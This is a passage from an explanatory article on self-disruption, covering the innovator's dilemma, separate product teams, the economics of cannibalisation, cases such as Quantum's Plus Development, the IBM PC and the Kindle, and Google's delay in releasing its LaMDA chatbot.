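# Self-disruption in AI companies: separate teams that build products able to replace the main one

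## What self-disruption is and why established companies avoid it

In July 2026 OpenAI released a new desktop app for its chatbot ChatGPT, based on Codex, the company's tool for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, anyone who already had the Codex app got the new app as an update, while the previous ChatGPT app continued as ChatGPT Classic.

Self-disruption means that a company deliberately builds a product that could replace its own main product. The established product is the parent product. Some companies hand the work to a product lab, a small team that sits apart from the main product line and builds experimental products. The product organisation is the larger part of the company, which maintains, sells and improves the products that customers already use. (People in the industry also say "lab" when they mean a whole company that trains its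 own large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. "AI developer" is a clearer name for a company of that kind.)

A product lab may release its work early as a research preview, which the company labels experimental and backs with fewer promises than a finished product. If the experiment succeeds, it may graduate, moving from the lab to a permanent team. It may also become a spin-out, in which the team leaves with its product to form a separate company. At AI companies the experiment is often an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as files, code or a browser to carry out a task over many steps.

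Cannibalisation happens when a company's new product takes sales from its older one. Suppose a company sells a subscription for $30 a month and launches a simpler one for $20. If 1,000 people buy the new subscription and 600 of them cancel the old one, the company takes in $20,000 a month from the new product and loses $18,000 from the old, a gain of $2,000. A start-up with no older product would gain the full $20,000 from the same 1,000 customers.

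Self-disruption is harder than an ordinary upgrade or a company-wide pivot because the parent product is still making money, and that money pays for the product that may replace it. In an ordinary upgrade, the same team sells a better version to the same customers on much the same terms, and nobody inside the company loses by it. A pivot is more drastic, but management moves everyone to the new business and gives up the old one, so the two do not compete for staff and money for long.

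Basic research is also different, since it need not lead to anything a customer can buy. The camera maker Polaroid had the research it needed to disrupt itself but never did so. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) recounts a case study by Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti, who found that Polaroid had developed a range of skills in digital imaging, but its managers could not put a new business model into practice and the company failed to enter the new markets.

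### How good management starves the new product

The best-known explanation for failures like this comes from Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes the dilemma as the risk that listening to customers and investing in the business will lead managers to ignore certain rivals. Christensen did not blame such failures on lazy or foolish managers.

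*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a review of the theory's history, restates its basic distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovations. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways its main customers already value, so the company can sell more to its best customers at higher margins. A disruptive innovation is at first worse than the existing product by the usual measures, but it is cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It appeals to people at the edge of the market or to people who had been buying nothing.

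In a 1995 article, reprinted in part in beSpacific's *Disruptive Technologies*, Joseph Bower and Christensen listed the questions a sensible manager asks about a project: whether the company's customers want it, how big the market will be, and whether it will make money. The answers are all good for a sustaining project. For a disruptive one, the customers don't want it, nobody knows how big the market will be, and it will make less money than what the company sells now. The better a manager is at asking these questions, the more reliably the money goes to the parent product.

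Most of this happens below the chief executive. Middle managers decide which proposals to push upwards, and they favour the ones with large markets and customers they can name. Christensen and colleagues note that this filtering goes on even when senior managers have explicitly said they want to enter new, disruptive markets. A chief executive who announces a new direction may therefore see very few proposals that follow it.

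Financial measures also discourage self-disruption. If a company with $100 million in sales and a 70% margin adds a product with $20 million in sales and a 30% margin, its profit rises by $6 million, but its overall margin falls to about 63%. Anyone whose job is to protect the margin will oppose the new product. Christensen and colleagues give a real example from the steel industry, where the large integrated mills gave up the market for reinforcing bar to cheaper "minimills". The large mills might have tried to keep that market if they had judged themselves by net profit per ton instead of by a ratio.

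In the last step, while the established company focuses elsewhere, the new product improves, often faster than customers' needs grow, until it is good enough for the mainstream. Higher margins give the newcomer a reason to move up towards richer customers and the established company a reason to retreat to the top of the market. By the time the established company's best customers want the new product, another company is already selling it.

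Money alone does not get established companies to disrupt themselves. Clark Gilbert, who studied how newspapers responded to digital media, found that managers released funds once they saw the new technology as a threat, but feeling threatened also made them cling harder to their existing routines. Established companies also tend to push a new technology into the market they already have. In the 1950s, RCA put transistors into its vacuum tube markets. Sony instead built transistor radios for teenagers, who had not been customers before, and later used the improved technology in televisions.

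Two qualifications to the theory matter for AI products. First, Christensen and colleagues stress that an innovation is disruptive only in relation to a particular company's way of making money. The internet, for example, suited mail-order retailers very well but hurt shops. Second, the new product need not be cheap. Ezra Zuckerman, replying in 2015 to critics of the theory, suggested that it could do without the idea that existing products overshoot what customers need. The damage comes from current customers not asking for the new product, which can happen merely because it is strange. How well the theory fits the historical record is disputed, and is best judged from the older cases.

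### A separate unit, or a separate unit with ties

If the parent product's customers and margins determine where a company invests, a new product needs an organisation that does not depend on them. Christensen therefore recommends an autonomous unit that finds its own customers and adopts its own processes. The unit also needs its own cost structure, because if it carries the parent's overheads, it will need the parent's prices to cover them and will end up chasing the parent's customers. A small unit with low overheads can value orders that the parent organisation would consider too small to pursue.

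Christensen thought a separate team was necessary only when the new technology had lower margins than the main business and had to serve different customers. He and his colleagues describe separation as the standard response in the literature, with broad empirical support, though they acknowledge that others dispute its primacy.

Those who recommend a separate unit agree that it needs its own processes and culture, but disagree about how completely it should cut its ties to the old business. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman's *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004) describes a company that runs its old and new businesses as separate units, joined only through senior management. The senior managers pass money, talent and customers from the old unit to the new one, and protect each from the habits of the other.

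Their account of the newspaper *USA Today* shows why they think the ties matter. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, asked Lorraine Cichowski to start an online news service and let her run it as she chose. She hired from outside and put her staff on a different floor from the newspaper, much as Christensen would have advised. By the end of the decade the site was making a small profit but growing slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and had no reason to help. The site ran short of cash and began to lose good people.

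Cichowski wanted a complete spin-out, but Curley chose to link the units through their leaders ("ties at the top"). In 2000 he put a different executive in charge of the site and kept its staff physically separate, but he required the heads of print, online and television to work together. They met every day to share out stories. Curley also replaced bonuses that depended on a single unit's results with one that depended on growth across all three. He removed executives who would not go along, 40% of the team according to O'Reilly and Tushman's 2004 article and five out of seven according to their 2008 paper.

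In their 2008 paper, O'Reilly and Tushman recommend an ambidextrous organisation only for new businesses that matter to the company's strategy and can use much of what the company already has, such as its sales channels or factories. If a business matters strategically but can use few of these resources, they advise running it as an independent unit. If it can share resources but matters little, the company can absorb it or contract it out. If it matters little and can share little, the company should let it go.

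Companies often develop direct replacements in independent units. In the 1970s the Swiss company Mettler-Toledo led the market for mechanical laboratory balances and expected electronic ones to replace them. It made both kinds in separately managed businesses that shared only a sales force, and dropped the mechanical balances once customers had switched. The ambidextrous design may not be the best choice for self-disruption, however. In O'Reilly and Tushman's own comparisons, it lost its advantage when the new product was a direct substitute for the old one, and simpler structures did as well or better.

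The economist Joshua Gans raises a different objection, to any arrangement that keeps the new team apart. Companies that set up an autonomous unit assume they can bring its technology back into the main business later. In *The Other Disruption* (2016), he argues that many cannot, because the new product changes how the parts fit together and the company has organised its staff around the old parts. After the iPhone appeared in 2007, BlackBerry could add a touch screen and a better browser to its phones, but it could not easily redesign the way it made them.

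Gans prefers companies that keep work on old and new technology together. His main example is Canon, which made equipment for printing circuits onto chips. Rebecca Henderson studied that industry through four changes in the basic design of the machines, and found that newcomers took more than half the market, on average, in their first year. Canon held its share throughout. Its engineers worked in close teams with experience of several generations of the technology, so they understood how a change in one part affected the others. Canon was routinely a few years behind its rivals with new generations, but Gans accepts that trade-off, and he thinks the companies that survive best are generally not the ones that perform best.

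Christensen and Gans focus on different obstacles. For Christensen, a new product fails because the parent company's managers will not fund it, and putting the product in a separate team helps. For Gans, a new product can fail even with all the funding it needs, because the parent company then has to integrate it, which is harder if the team was separate. A company that separates its product lab to protect its funding therefore also has to plan for integration.

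### The arithmetic of replacing one's own product

Economists have also asked whether, internal politics aside, an established company has as much to gain from a new product as an outsider does. Two classic papers give opposite answers.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared the value of an invention to a monopolist with its value to an inventor in a competitive industry. Suppose an incumbent's old product earns $100 million, and a new one that would replace it completely would earn $130 million. Building the new product would gain the incumbent only $30 million, but it would gain an outsider the full $130 million. If development costs $50 million, only the outsider has a financial reason to go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect. An incumbent has a weaker incentive to innovate because part of the new profit only replaces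 profit it already earns.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the incumbent will keep earning 100 if it does nothing, because Arrow's monopolist is safe from entry. The second is that the new product completely replaces the old one. If the old product still earned 50 alongside it, the incumbent would gain 80 instead of 30. The third is that the old product doesn't limit what the outsider can charge. If customers can fall back on the old product, the outsider will earn less than 130.

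Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed the first of these assumptions in 1982. In their model, an outsider is ready to develop the new product if the incumbent does not. The incumbent still earns 130 if it moves first. If the outsider moves first, the two companies compete, and the incumbent might earn 40 and the outsider 50, for example. Moving first is then worth 90 to the incumbent (130 minus 40) and 50 to the outsider, so the incumbent can justify spending more than the outsider can, and it should move first.

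| Who is deciding | Earns if it builds the product | Earns if it does not | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, safe from entry (Arrow) | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Outsider who would take the whole market (Arrow) | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Incumbent facing a ready outsider (Gilbert and Newbery) | 130 | 40 | 90 |
| Outsider who would share the market (Gilbert and Newbery) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The incumbent will outbid the outsider when M − I is greater than E, where M is what the incumbent earns if it alone controls the new product, I is what it keeps if the outsider gets there first, and E is what the outsider then earns. Equivalently, M must be greater than I + E. This usually holds because a company with both products doesn't have to cut prices as two competitors would. Here M is 130 and I + E is 40 + 50, or 90.

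The two results are opposite because that rule does not include the old profit of 100. Arrow's incumbent keeps the 100 if it does not build the new product, while Gilbert and Newbery's loses it either way. If development costs 45, an incumbent that is safe from entry will not build the product, since it would gain only 30. But if an outsider is ready to pay the 45 for a return of 50, the incumbent should build it. At a cost of 60, the outsider would stay away, so the incumbent would be back in Arrow's position, with no reason to build.

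Gilbert and Newbery's model also depends on strong assumptions. Whoever moves first must be able to shut the other out, which a patent does in their model. Writing software first does not usually stop others from writing something similar. If the outsider is going to enter regardless, the incumbent can only choose whether to compete with a new product. Its position might be worth 60 with the new product and 40 without it, which leaves 20 at stake rather than 90. The model assumes too that spending enough money guarantees a result by a known date. When nobody knows how long development will take, the incumbent keeps collecting its 100 while it waits and the outsider collects nothing, so some of the replacement effect returns.

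An incumbent can also move first without releasing a product. Suppose the new product would earn the incumbent only 95, compared with 100 from the old one, but an outsider selling it would cut the incumbent's earnings to 40. Keeping the product from the outsider would still be worth up to 60 to the incumbent, which could outbid the outsider for the patent and leave it unused. Gilbert and Newbery discussed these "sleeping patents". A company can fund a product lab for the same defensive reason and never release the lab's best work to the parent product's customers.

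Both models treat the company as a single decision-maker, so Christensen's account is useful for explaining what happens inside it. A company may be in Gilbert and Newbery's position, with an outsider about to launch, while its budget process still compares each new project with this year's 100. The project then looks like a gain of 30 when 90 is at stake. A manager whose bonus depends on the parent product's sales has little reason to correct the figure, since a customer who leaves for the company's own new product reduces those sales as much as one who leaves for a rival.

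## Before AI: disk drives, the IBM PC and the Kindle

Christensen first worked out his theory on hard disk drives, an industry in which products and companies came and went unusually fast. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he explains that a friend told him people who study genetics avoid humans, whose generations are thirty years apart, and study fruit flies, which live and die within a day.

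Disk drives had generations too, which engineers named after the diameter of the disk. Mainframes used 14-inch drives and minicomputers used 8-inch ones. Desktop PCs used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Each time the size changed, many established manufacturers switched to the new one late or not at all.

### Quantum and Plus Development

Quantum, a Californian company that started in 1980 with 8-inch drives, came through these changes with the help of a separate company, Plus Development. According to Quantum's *Corporate Background* (1985), a reference book for investors, Quantum set up Plus in November 1983 as a majority-owned subsidiary. Steve Berkley, who had spent three years at Quantum, ran it. Several of his senior colleagues also came from Quantum, but he hired his heads of marketing and sales from companies that sold modems and software for personal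 computers. Quantum's organisation chart put the president of Plus directly under Quantum's president, James Patterson.

Plus could ignore most of what Quantum's business depended on. Quantum sold drives through its own sales force to computer manufacturers such as Wang, Siemens and Xerox, which put them into systems that several people shared. Plus sold through shops, distributors and resellers to people who already owned a PC. Quantum made its drives in California and Puerto Rico, while a Japanese company, Matsushita Kotobuki, made Plus's product.

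That product was the Hardcard, which Plus unveiled in June 1985. It was a 10-megabyte hard drive with a 3.5-inch disk, mounted on a card that the owner could plug into a slot in an IBM PC. Quantum estimated that 2.5 million people had bought IBM PCs or compatible machines with only floppy disk drives, and it hoped to sell them the Hardcard as an upgrade.

The Hardcard therefore took little or nothing from Quantum's existing sales, so the replacement effect hardly applied to the decision to fund Plus. Thomas Rooney, an analyst at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, told investors in August 1985 that Quantum's new products would add revenue from above and below its traditional range of 20 to 40 megabytes. Quantum could also afford the experiment. In the year to March 1985 it earned $21 million on revenue of $120 million, and it had no debt.

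Quantum, a maker of 8-inch drives, launched its own 5.25-inch drives in November 1982, a year before it founded Plus. The story is often told as if Quantum had missed that generation and the subsidiary had rescued it. Quantum kept most of its 8-inch customers and won about a quarter of the market in the first year of production. Christensen criticizes it for launching the drives years after the first companies to make that size.

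By Christensen's account, sales of Quantum's older drives had mostly disappeared by 1987. Quantum then bought the remaining shares in Plus and gave Plus's executives its top jobs. They replaced the older drives by adapting the 3.5-inch technology for computer manufacturers. An undated company history, *Quantum Corporation*, gives Quantum's later share of the 3.5-inch market as 20% and its revenue as $1.69 billion.

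The Hardcard business stayed small. Plus had revenue of $52 million in 1990, and StorageNewsletter asked at the time whether the subsidiary had become insignificant. In October 1991 Quantum merged Plus with its distribution business. According to *History (1991): Plus Development to Merge With Quantum Distribution* (Maleval, 2020), the president of Plus took charge of the combined unit and reported to David Brown, Quantum's vice chairman and chief operating officer. Brown had been one of Plus's managers in 1985.

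Quantum got more from its subsidiary Plus's managers, manufacturing partner and experience with small disks than from the Hardcard, the product it had set Plus up to sell. Hardcard sales alone would therefore have understated Plus's value.

### IBM's group in Boca Raton

IBM used a separate team to build its personal computer. In the summer of 1980, William Lowe, who ran IBM's laboratory in Boca Raton, Florida, proposed to the company's top management committee that IBM quickly build a small computer from parts it could buy. Frank Cary, IBM's chairman, backed the idea. Don Estridge took over the team later that year, and IBM announced the PC in August 1981.

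The group had direct access to IBM's top executives and could skip many of the reviews that ordinary projects had to pass. It could also ignore IBM's habit of making its own components, so it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and IBM's own factories had to compete with outside suppliers for its orders. The group sold the PC through retailers such as Sears and ComputerLand as well as IBM's sales force, and published the technical details so that other companies could make software and add-on cards.

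Some of the engineers had just worked under IBM's normal procedures. David Bradley told Henner Thomsen of the podcast Stay Forever that he joined the PC team in September 1980. He wrote the PC's BIOS, the basic code that lets a computer's software use its hardware. He had spent the previous two years on the DataMaster, a small business computer. Bradley has written elsewhere that the DataMaster was delayed by almost a year because the team was told to make its programming language match that of a larger IBM machine. IBM announced the DataMaster a few weeks before the PC, at several times the price.

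The PC far outsold IBM's forecast of a quarter of a million machines over five years. In 1983 IBM turned the group into a full division, which grew to about 10,000 people. Success had made the division too large to remain an exception, so IBM put it back under the company's ordinary planning and controls. The division's cheaper home computer, the PCjr, failed. In 1985 IBM moved Estridge to another job and brought Lowe back to run the division.

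IBM then lost its lead in the market it had created. Compaq, which made PC-compatible machines, sold a computer with Intel's new 386 processor in 1986, the year before IBM did. In 1987 IBM launched the PS/2 line, with an internal design that rivals would have to license, but most of the industry kept using the old design. In 2005 IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

The early decisions contributed to the decline, as did the end of the group's independence. Outside parts let the team finish in a year, but Compaq could buy the same parts. The operating system was even more valuable than the parts. As Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh explain in MIT Sloan Management Review, IBM's backing convinced buyers that others would adopt Microsoft's system, and each new customer then gave the next one more reason to choose it. Even if the group had stayed independent, it would have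 faced rivals with the same processor and software.

The PC was also only partly a case of self-disruption. It competed with small IBM machines such as the DataMaster, but IBM's main business was mainframes, which it still sells. Lowe proposed entering a market where IBM had almost no business to lose.

### Amazon and the Kindle

Amazon's move into digital books was a more direct attack on its own business. In 2004 its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, took Steve Kessel off the business that sold books, music and films on disc, which brought in about three quarters of the company's revenue. He put Kessel in charge of digital media, reporting directly to Bezos. Brad Stone's history of the company, *The Everything Store* (2013), reports that Bezos told Kessel, "Your job is to kill your own business."

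Kessel gave up his old job when he took the new one. In *Working Backwards* (2021), former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr write that Bezos thought anyone who ran both businesses would always give priority to the one that already had customers. Kessel also no longer had print sales to protect, which avoided the problem of the manager whose bonus depends on the parent product.

Amazon had little experience making devices, so it set up a hardware company in California, Lab126, and hired engineers from outside. Kessel's group could spend for years without a product to sell, and it could ignore the profit margin on individual books. When the Kindle went on sale in November 2007 for $399, Amazon priced many new bestsellers at $9.99, often less than it paid the publisher. The group still relied on Amazon's website, customers and relationships with publishers, so it combined separation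 with shared resources, as O'Reilly and Tushman recommend.

Digital books soon outsold printed ones at Amazon. The company announced in July 2010 that over the previous three months it had sold 143 Kindle books for every 100 hardcovers. In May 2011 it said that since the start of April it had sold 105 Kindle books for every 100 printed books of all kinds, not counting free titles.

Printed books kept selling, however. Amazon said in its 2010 announcement that its hardcover sales were still growing. In the United States, the sales tracker BookScan counted about 590 million printed books sold in 2012 and more than 800 million in 2021, although part of the increase came from counting more shops. The market share of digital books levelled off, and many readers continued to buy both print and digital books.

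Amazon does not report its print sales separately, so nobody outside the company can work out how many it lost to the Kindle. A Kindle sale could replace a paperback that Amazon would have sold anyway, or bring in a new customer who would otherwise have gone to the bookshop chain Borders. Borders was late with its own electronic reader and closed its shops in 2011. A business professor whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed said that Borders had needed all its customers to cover its fixed costs, and could no longer cover them once Amazon began to take some of those customers.

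Kessel therefore did not kill the print business he had been running, and the Kindle became a permanent part of Amazon alongside it. Bezos had planned for digital books to replace print much more completely than they did. That was a good mistake for Amazon to make, because if digital books had replaced print, Amazon would have owned the leading digital shop.

### Comparing many attempts at once

Case studies like these cannot show whether a separate team caused the success, because each company tried only one arrangement at a time. A 2004 article by O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They sorted the projects by structure and tracked both the new product and the old business.

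| Structure of the project | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ambidextrous: a separate unit tied to the company through senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |
| Functional: inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team, outside the normal hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Separate unit without support from senior management | 4 | None |

Some companies changed structure partway through a project, which gives a better comparison because the company and the project stayed the same. Eight projects switched to an ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of those got substantially worse.

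Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, is one of the successes. In 1991 its president, Glenn Bradley, started six projects, including daily disposable lenses that could replace its conventional ones. To pay for them, he cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses. Each new project had its own research, finance and marketing staff, and the daily disposables team worked in Germany, far from the head office in Atlanta. The project leaders all reported to one vice president, Adrian Hunter, who knew the old business well and settled conflicts over resources. Bradley asked some executives who fought the change to leave. Ten years later annual sales had risen from about $300 million to more than $1 billion, and conventional lenses had stayed profitable enough to help pay for the new ones.

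The percentages deserve some caution, partly because the groups are small. A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so the article must have counted some projects in a way it does not explain. A project could also count as a success without good sales if the company had put what it learned to practical use. Chief executives are likely to give their own attention and a seat at executive meetings to the projects they believe in most, and those projects might have done well under any structure. The 90% is also a poor guide to self-disruption, because the ambidextrous design had no advantage for direct substitutes.

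In *Organizing for Radical Product Innovation* (1998), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis surveyed business units in computer hardware, photonics and telecommunications. They measured how willing each unit was to reduce the value of its own past investments, such as its existing sales, equipment and skills. This "willingness to cannibalize" predicted radical new products better than company size did. Units were more willing to do this when they competed with other units in the company, when champions of new products had influence, and when managers paid attention to future as well as current customers.

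The study measured both attitudes and innovation by surveying managers at a single point in time. A manager whose company has just launched a radical product may well describe the company as willing to cannibalise, so the survey cannot establish which came first. A later Dutch study, *Unraveling willingness to cannibalize*, split the attitude into three dimensions and tested them on small and medium-sized companies. Two of the three were associated with more radical products, and the study also found a positive correlation with financial performance. These findings are also correlations, but they come from a different country and smaller companies.

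In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) also questioned whether large incumbents are as timid as their reputation suggests. They traced the origins of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Small companies and newcomers had the better record early in the period, but large incumbents introduced most of the innovations after the Second World War.

### How much of the delay was cannibalisation?

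None of this research separates the fear of cannibalisation from the other reasons an established company might be slow. The economist Mitsuru Igami tried to separate them for disk drives in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), and concluded that cannibalisation can explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), describes the method in detail and gives a slightly lower figure, 51%. Igami used an annual industry directory that covered 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Across all the changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the next generation of drives, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. He focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 because both sizes went into desktop PCs and competed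 directly.

Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, which determines how many sales a company's new drive would take from its old one. He then worked out the profit a company could expect in each year, given how many rivals were making each kind of drive. Finally, he estimated the one-off costs of switching or entering that best explain when companies actually switched, entered or left. He assumed that companies look ahead and choose whatever will earn them the most over time.

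Igami used the model to simulate the industry's history with one incentive removed at a time. He measured the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference in the share of each group that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the early years.

| What the 2013 simulation removes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 |
| Incumbents' worry about cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| Companies' motive to move before their rivals | 16.5 |
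| Incumbents' cost advantage | 51.7 |

Igami simulated the industry without cannibalisation by splitting every incumbent into two independent businesses: a "legacy" division that made the old drives and a "corporate venture" that could develop the new ones. Each based its decisions only on its own profits. This arrangement, which is close to the autonomous unit that Christensen recommends, cut the gap between incumbents and entrants by about half. By the 1990s in the simulation, roughly as many incumbents as entrants were making 3.5-inch drives.

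The gap grew when Igami removed the motive to move first from the model, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies. That motive did not last long. An incumbent's modeled chance of switching in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, then dropped to about 1% because a dozen companies were already making the new drives. One more could not expect to recover its costs, so an incumbent that had not yet switched was usually right to stay out.

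Igami estimated that switching cost established companies less than half as much as entering cost newcomers. If bureaucracy had made the established companies slow, one would expect switching to cost them more. The comparison is slightly biased in their favour, since a newcomer's costs include getting into the industry at all, and Igami thought newcomers might be better at the innovation itself. Even so, he suggested that much of what other researchers had called organisational inertia could be an effect of cannibalisation.

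Christensen and Igami explain the same industry differently. In Christensen's account, the incumbent waits by mistake because its budget process hides the value of the new product. In Igami's model, the incumbent adds up the profits from both products and correctly decides to wait. A separate unit would make the incumbent move sooner, but that would not necessarily make its shareholders richer.

The estimate depends on a model in which companies foresee demand and costs perfectly, which leaves out the uncertainty that Christensen thought mattered so much. Igami also couldn't calculate margins of error for the estimated costs of switching and entering. The 57% suggests that cannibalisation was a large part of the delay in this industry, but the share may differ in others.

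### Do Christensen's own cases fit his theory?

In 2015, King and Baatartogtokh published a study of 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*. They asked experts on each industry whether the history matched the theory. According to Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017), they interviewed 82 experts, of whom 58% were academics and 14% had worked in the industries concerned. To avoid leading the experts, the researchers did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the interview.

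They broke the theory into four elements and counted the cases that had each one. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results:

| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

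Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements, among them Salesforce, the accounting program QuickBooks and Amazon. The scoring favored Christensen, because the researchers counted an element as present when experts on the same case disagreed about it.

Digitopoly points out that the study takes the theory very literally, and the 9% figure does depend heavily on one element. Only 17 of the 77 cases involved improvements beyond what customers needed, so no more than 17 could have passed the whole test. Anyone who thinks, as Ezra Zuckerman does, that the theory doesn't need that element will find the 9% less damaging. The other counts are harder to dismiss. In 30 cases, experts did not think the incumbents could have responded, and in 29 they did not think the incumbents had floundered.

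A separate team would have been little help to many of these companies. King and Baatartogtokh mention American steelmakers, which had promised pensions and health care they could no longer afford, and postal services, which had neither the skills nor the freedom to compete with AOL in email. In at least 30% of the cases, incumbents were outnumbered. Hundreds of companies, including established ones, tried ideas in a new market, and because most of them were newcomers, most of the winners were too.

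The theory has also led to poor predictions about disk drives, the industry it came from. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that disk drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier small formats. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Twenty years later, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry, and nobody made 1.8-inch ones. One expert told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive, but Seagate and its competitors had responded well to most such threats.

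King and Baatartogtokh think the theory works as a warning to managers about short-sightedness but fails as a forecast of what most companies will do. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on disruptive innovation, found that the theory still had unresolved issues, and proposed a new definition.

### The trouble with choosing winners

A critic quoted on downes.ca describes *The Innovator's Dilemma* as "a set of handpicked case studies". The same objection applies to Plus Development, the IBM PC and the Kindle, which people remember because they succeeded.

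Looking only at successful companies can make separate teams seem more effective than they are. Suppose 100 companies try to replace their main product. Ninety set up a separate team, and nine of them succeed. The other ten keep the work in the main organisation, and two of them succeed. A writer who studies only the 11 successes will find that nine had separate teams and may conclude that separation improves the chance of success. But 20% of the companies that kept the work in-house succeeded, compared with 10% of those that set up separate teams.

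To avoid the error, a researcher has to count the failures, but they are hard to find because companies have no reason to publicise small teams that they closed after a year. IBM set up other independent units in the early 1980s, including ones for robots and laboratory instruments, and few people now write about them.

The studies differ in how well they avoid selection bias. Igami's does so best, because his directory listed companies that failed as well as those that survived, including some that announced a drive but never shipped it. O'Reilly and Tushman included failed projects but chose which companies to study. King and Baatartogtokh studied examples that Christensen had picked to illustrate his theory, which makes it more striking that the examples often did not fit it. Because they studied only those examples, they cannot estimate how often disruption happens in general.

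### Applying the evidence to software

Some of these findings should apply to software. Cannibalisation depends on how easily customers can switch between products, and two programs that do the same job can be at least as close substitutes as two sizes of disk drive. A software company that judges a new product by its effect on total profit therefore has the same reason to wait as Igami's incumbents did. It can also do what Amazon did and put someone with no responsibility for the old product in charge of the new one.

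King and Baatartogtokh's observation that thousands of people could start online companies, because doing so took little investment in physical assets, may be even more relevant. An established software company can run a handful of experiments while outsiders run thousands, so an outsider may well find the best idea even if the company's managers make no mistakes. A product lab improves the company's odds by adding experiments, but outsiders are still more likely to find the best idea.

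Other results are harder to apply to AI companies. To switch to a new drive, a manufacturer had to find a workable combination of components, build new assembly lines and learn to produce in volume, and its experience helped keep the cost down. Writing a new program requires none of that manufacturing. In Igami's simulation, incumbents fell much further behind when they lost their cost advantage, but he set the costs of incumbents and entrants midway between the two groups' original costs. He did not simulate an industry where everyone can build the new product cheaply.

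Established software companies can also offer a new product to all their existing users in an update. Quantum lacked this advantage, because Plus needed different shops, salespeople and customers to sell the Hardcard. An update makes the first customers easier to find, but it also means the new product takes sales from the old one sooner. For several years, Plus's sales added to Quantum's own, but a software company that releases a substitute to its own subscribers may have no such period.

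The timescales also differ. Ciba Vision's results took five to ten years to appear, and the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives lasted more than a decade. Companies had time to set up a unit, find that it was too isolated or too closely controlled, and reorganise it, as *USA Today* did. None of these studies measured what happens when a product can become outdated within months.

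## Google: chatbots, Google Labs and the search business

Google had a working chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It also had the business that a chatbot was most likely to hurt, search advertising. In 2021 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $258 billion, of which $149 billion came from Google Search and closely related advertising. Google earns most of that money when people click on advertisements next to their search results, and people who have already read a direct answer have less reason to click on anything.

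### Why Google held LaMDA back

In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject. Its developers included Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer. Shazeer had also co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google demonstrated Meena's successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021 but did not release it.

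In March 2023 Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal reported that De Freitas and Shazeer had asked to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down, in at least one case because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked them to stay. Shazeer later said that large companies had too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a licensing deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion. Shazeer left again for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to State of AI's *The Great Unbundling of the AI Lab* (2026).

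LaMDA had serious faults. In a January 2022 paper, its developers reported that making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety and factual accuracy. They made more progress on those by training it on ratings from paid workers and letting it look things up. In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered three narrow demonstrations, including one meant to keep the conversation on dogs.

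Google's leaders explained their caution about chatbots at a staff meeting in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that the company had far more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Dean said that people expect correct answers from Google and that chatbots make things up. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready to be a product. In December 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had been too scared to release a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things.

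Cost was another obstacle. Hennessy told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the figure to fall quickly. Reuters also reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google's costs could rise by $6 billion a year if a chatbot answered half of its searches with 50-word answers. Alphabet could have afforded that, since its operating profit in 2022 was $75 billion. Cost also cannot explain why Google refused a small public demonstration.

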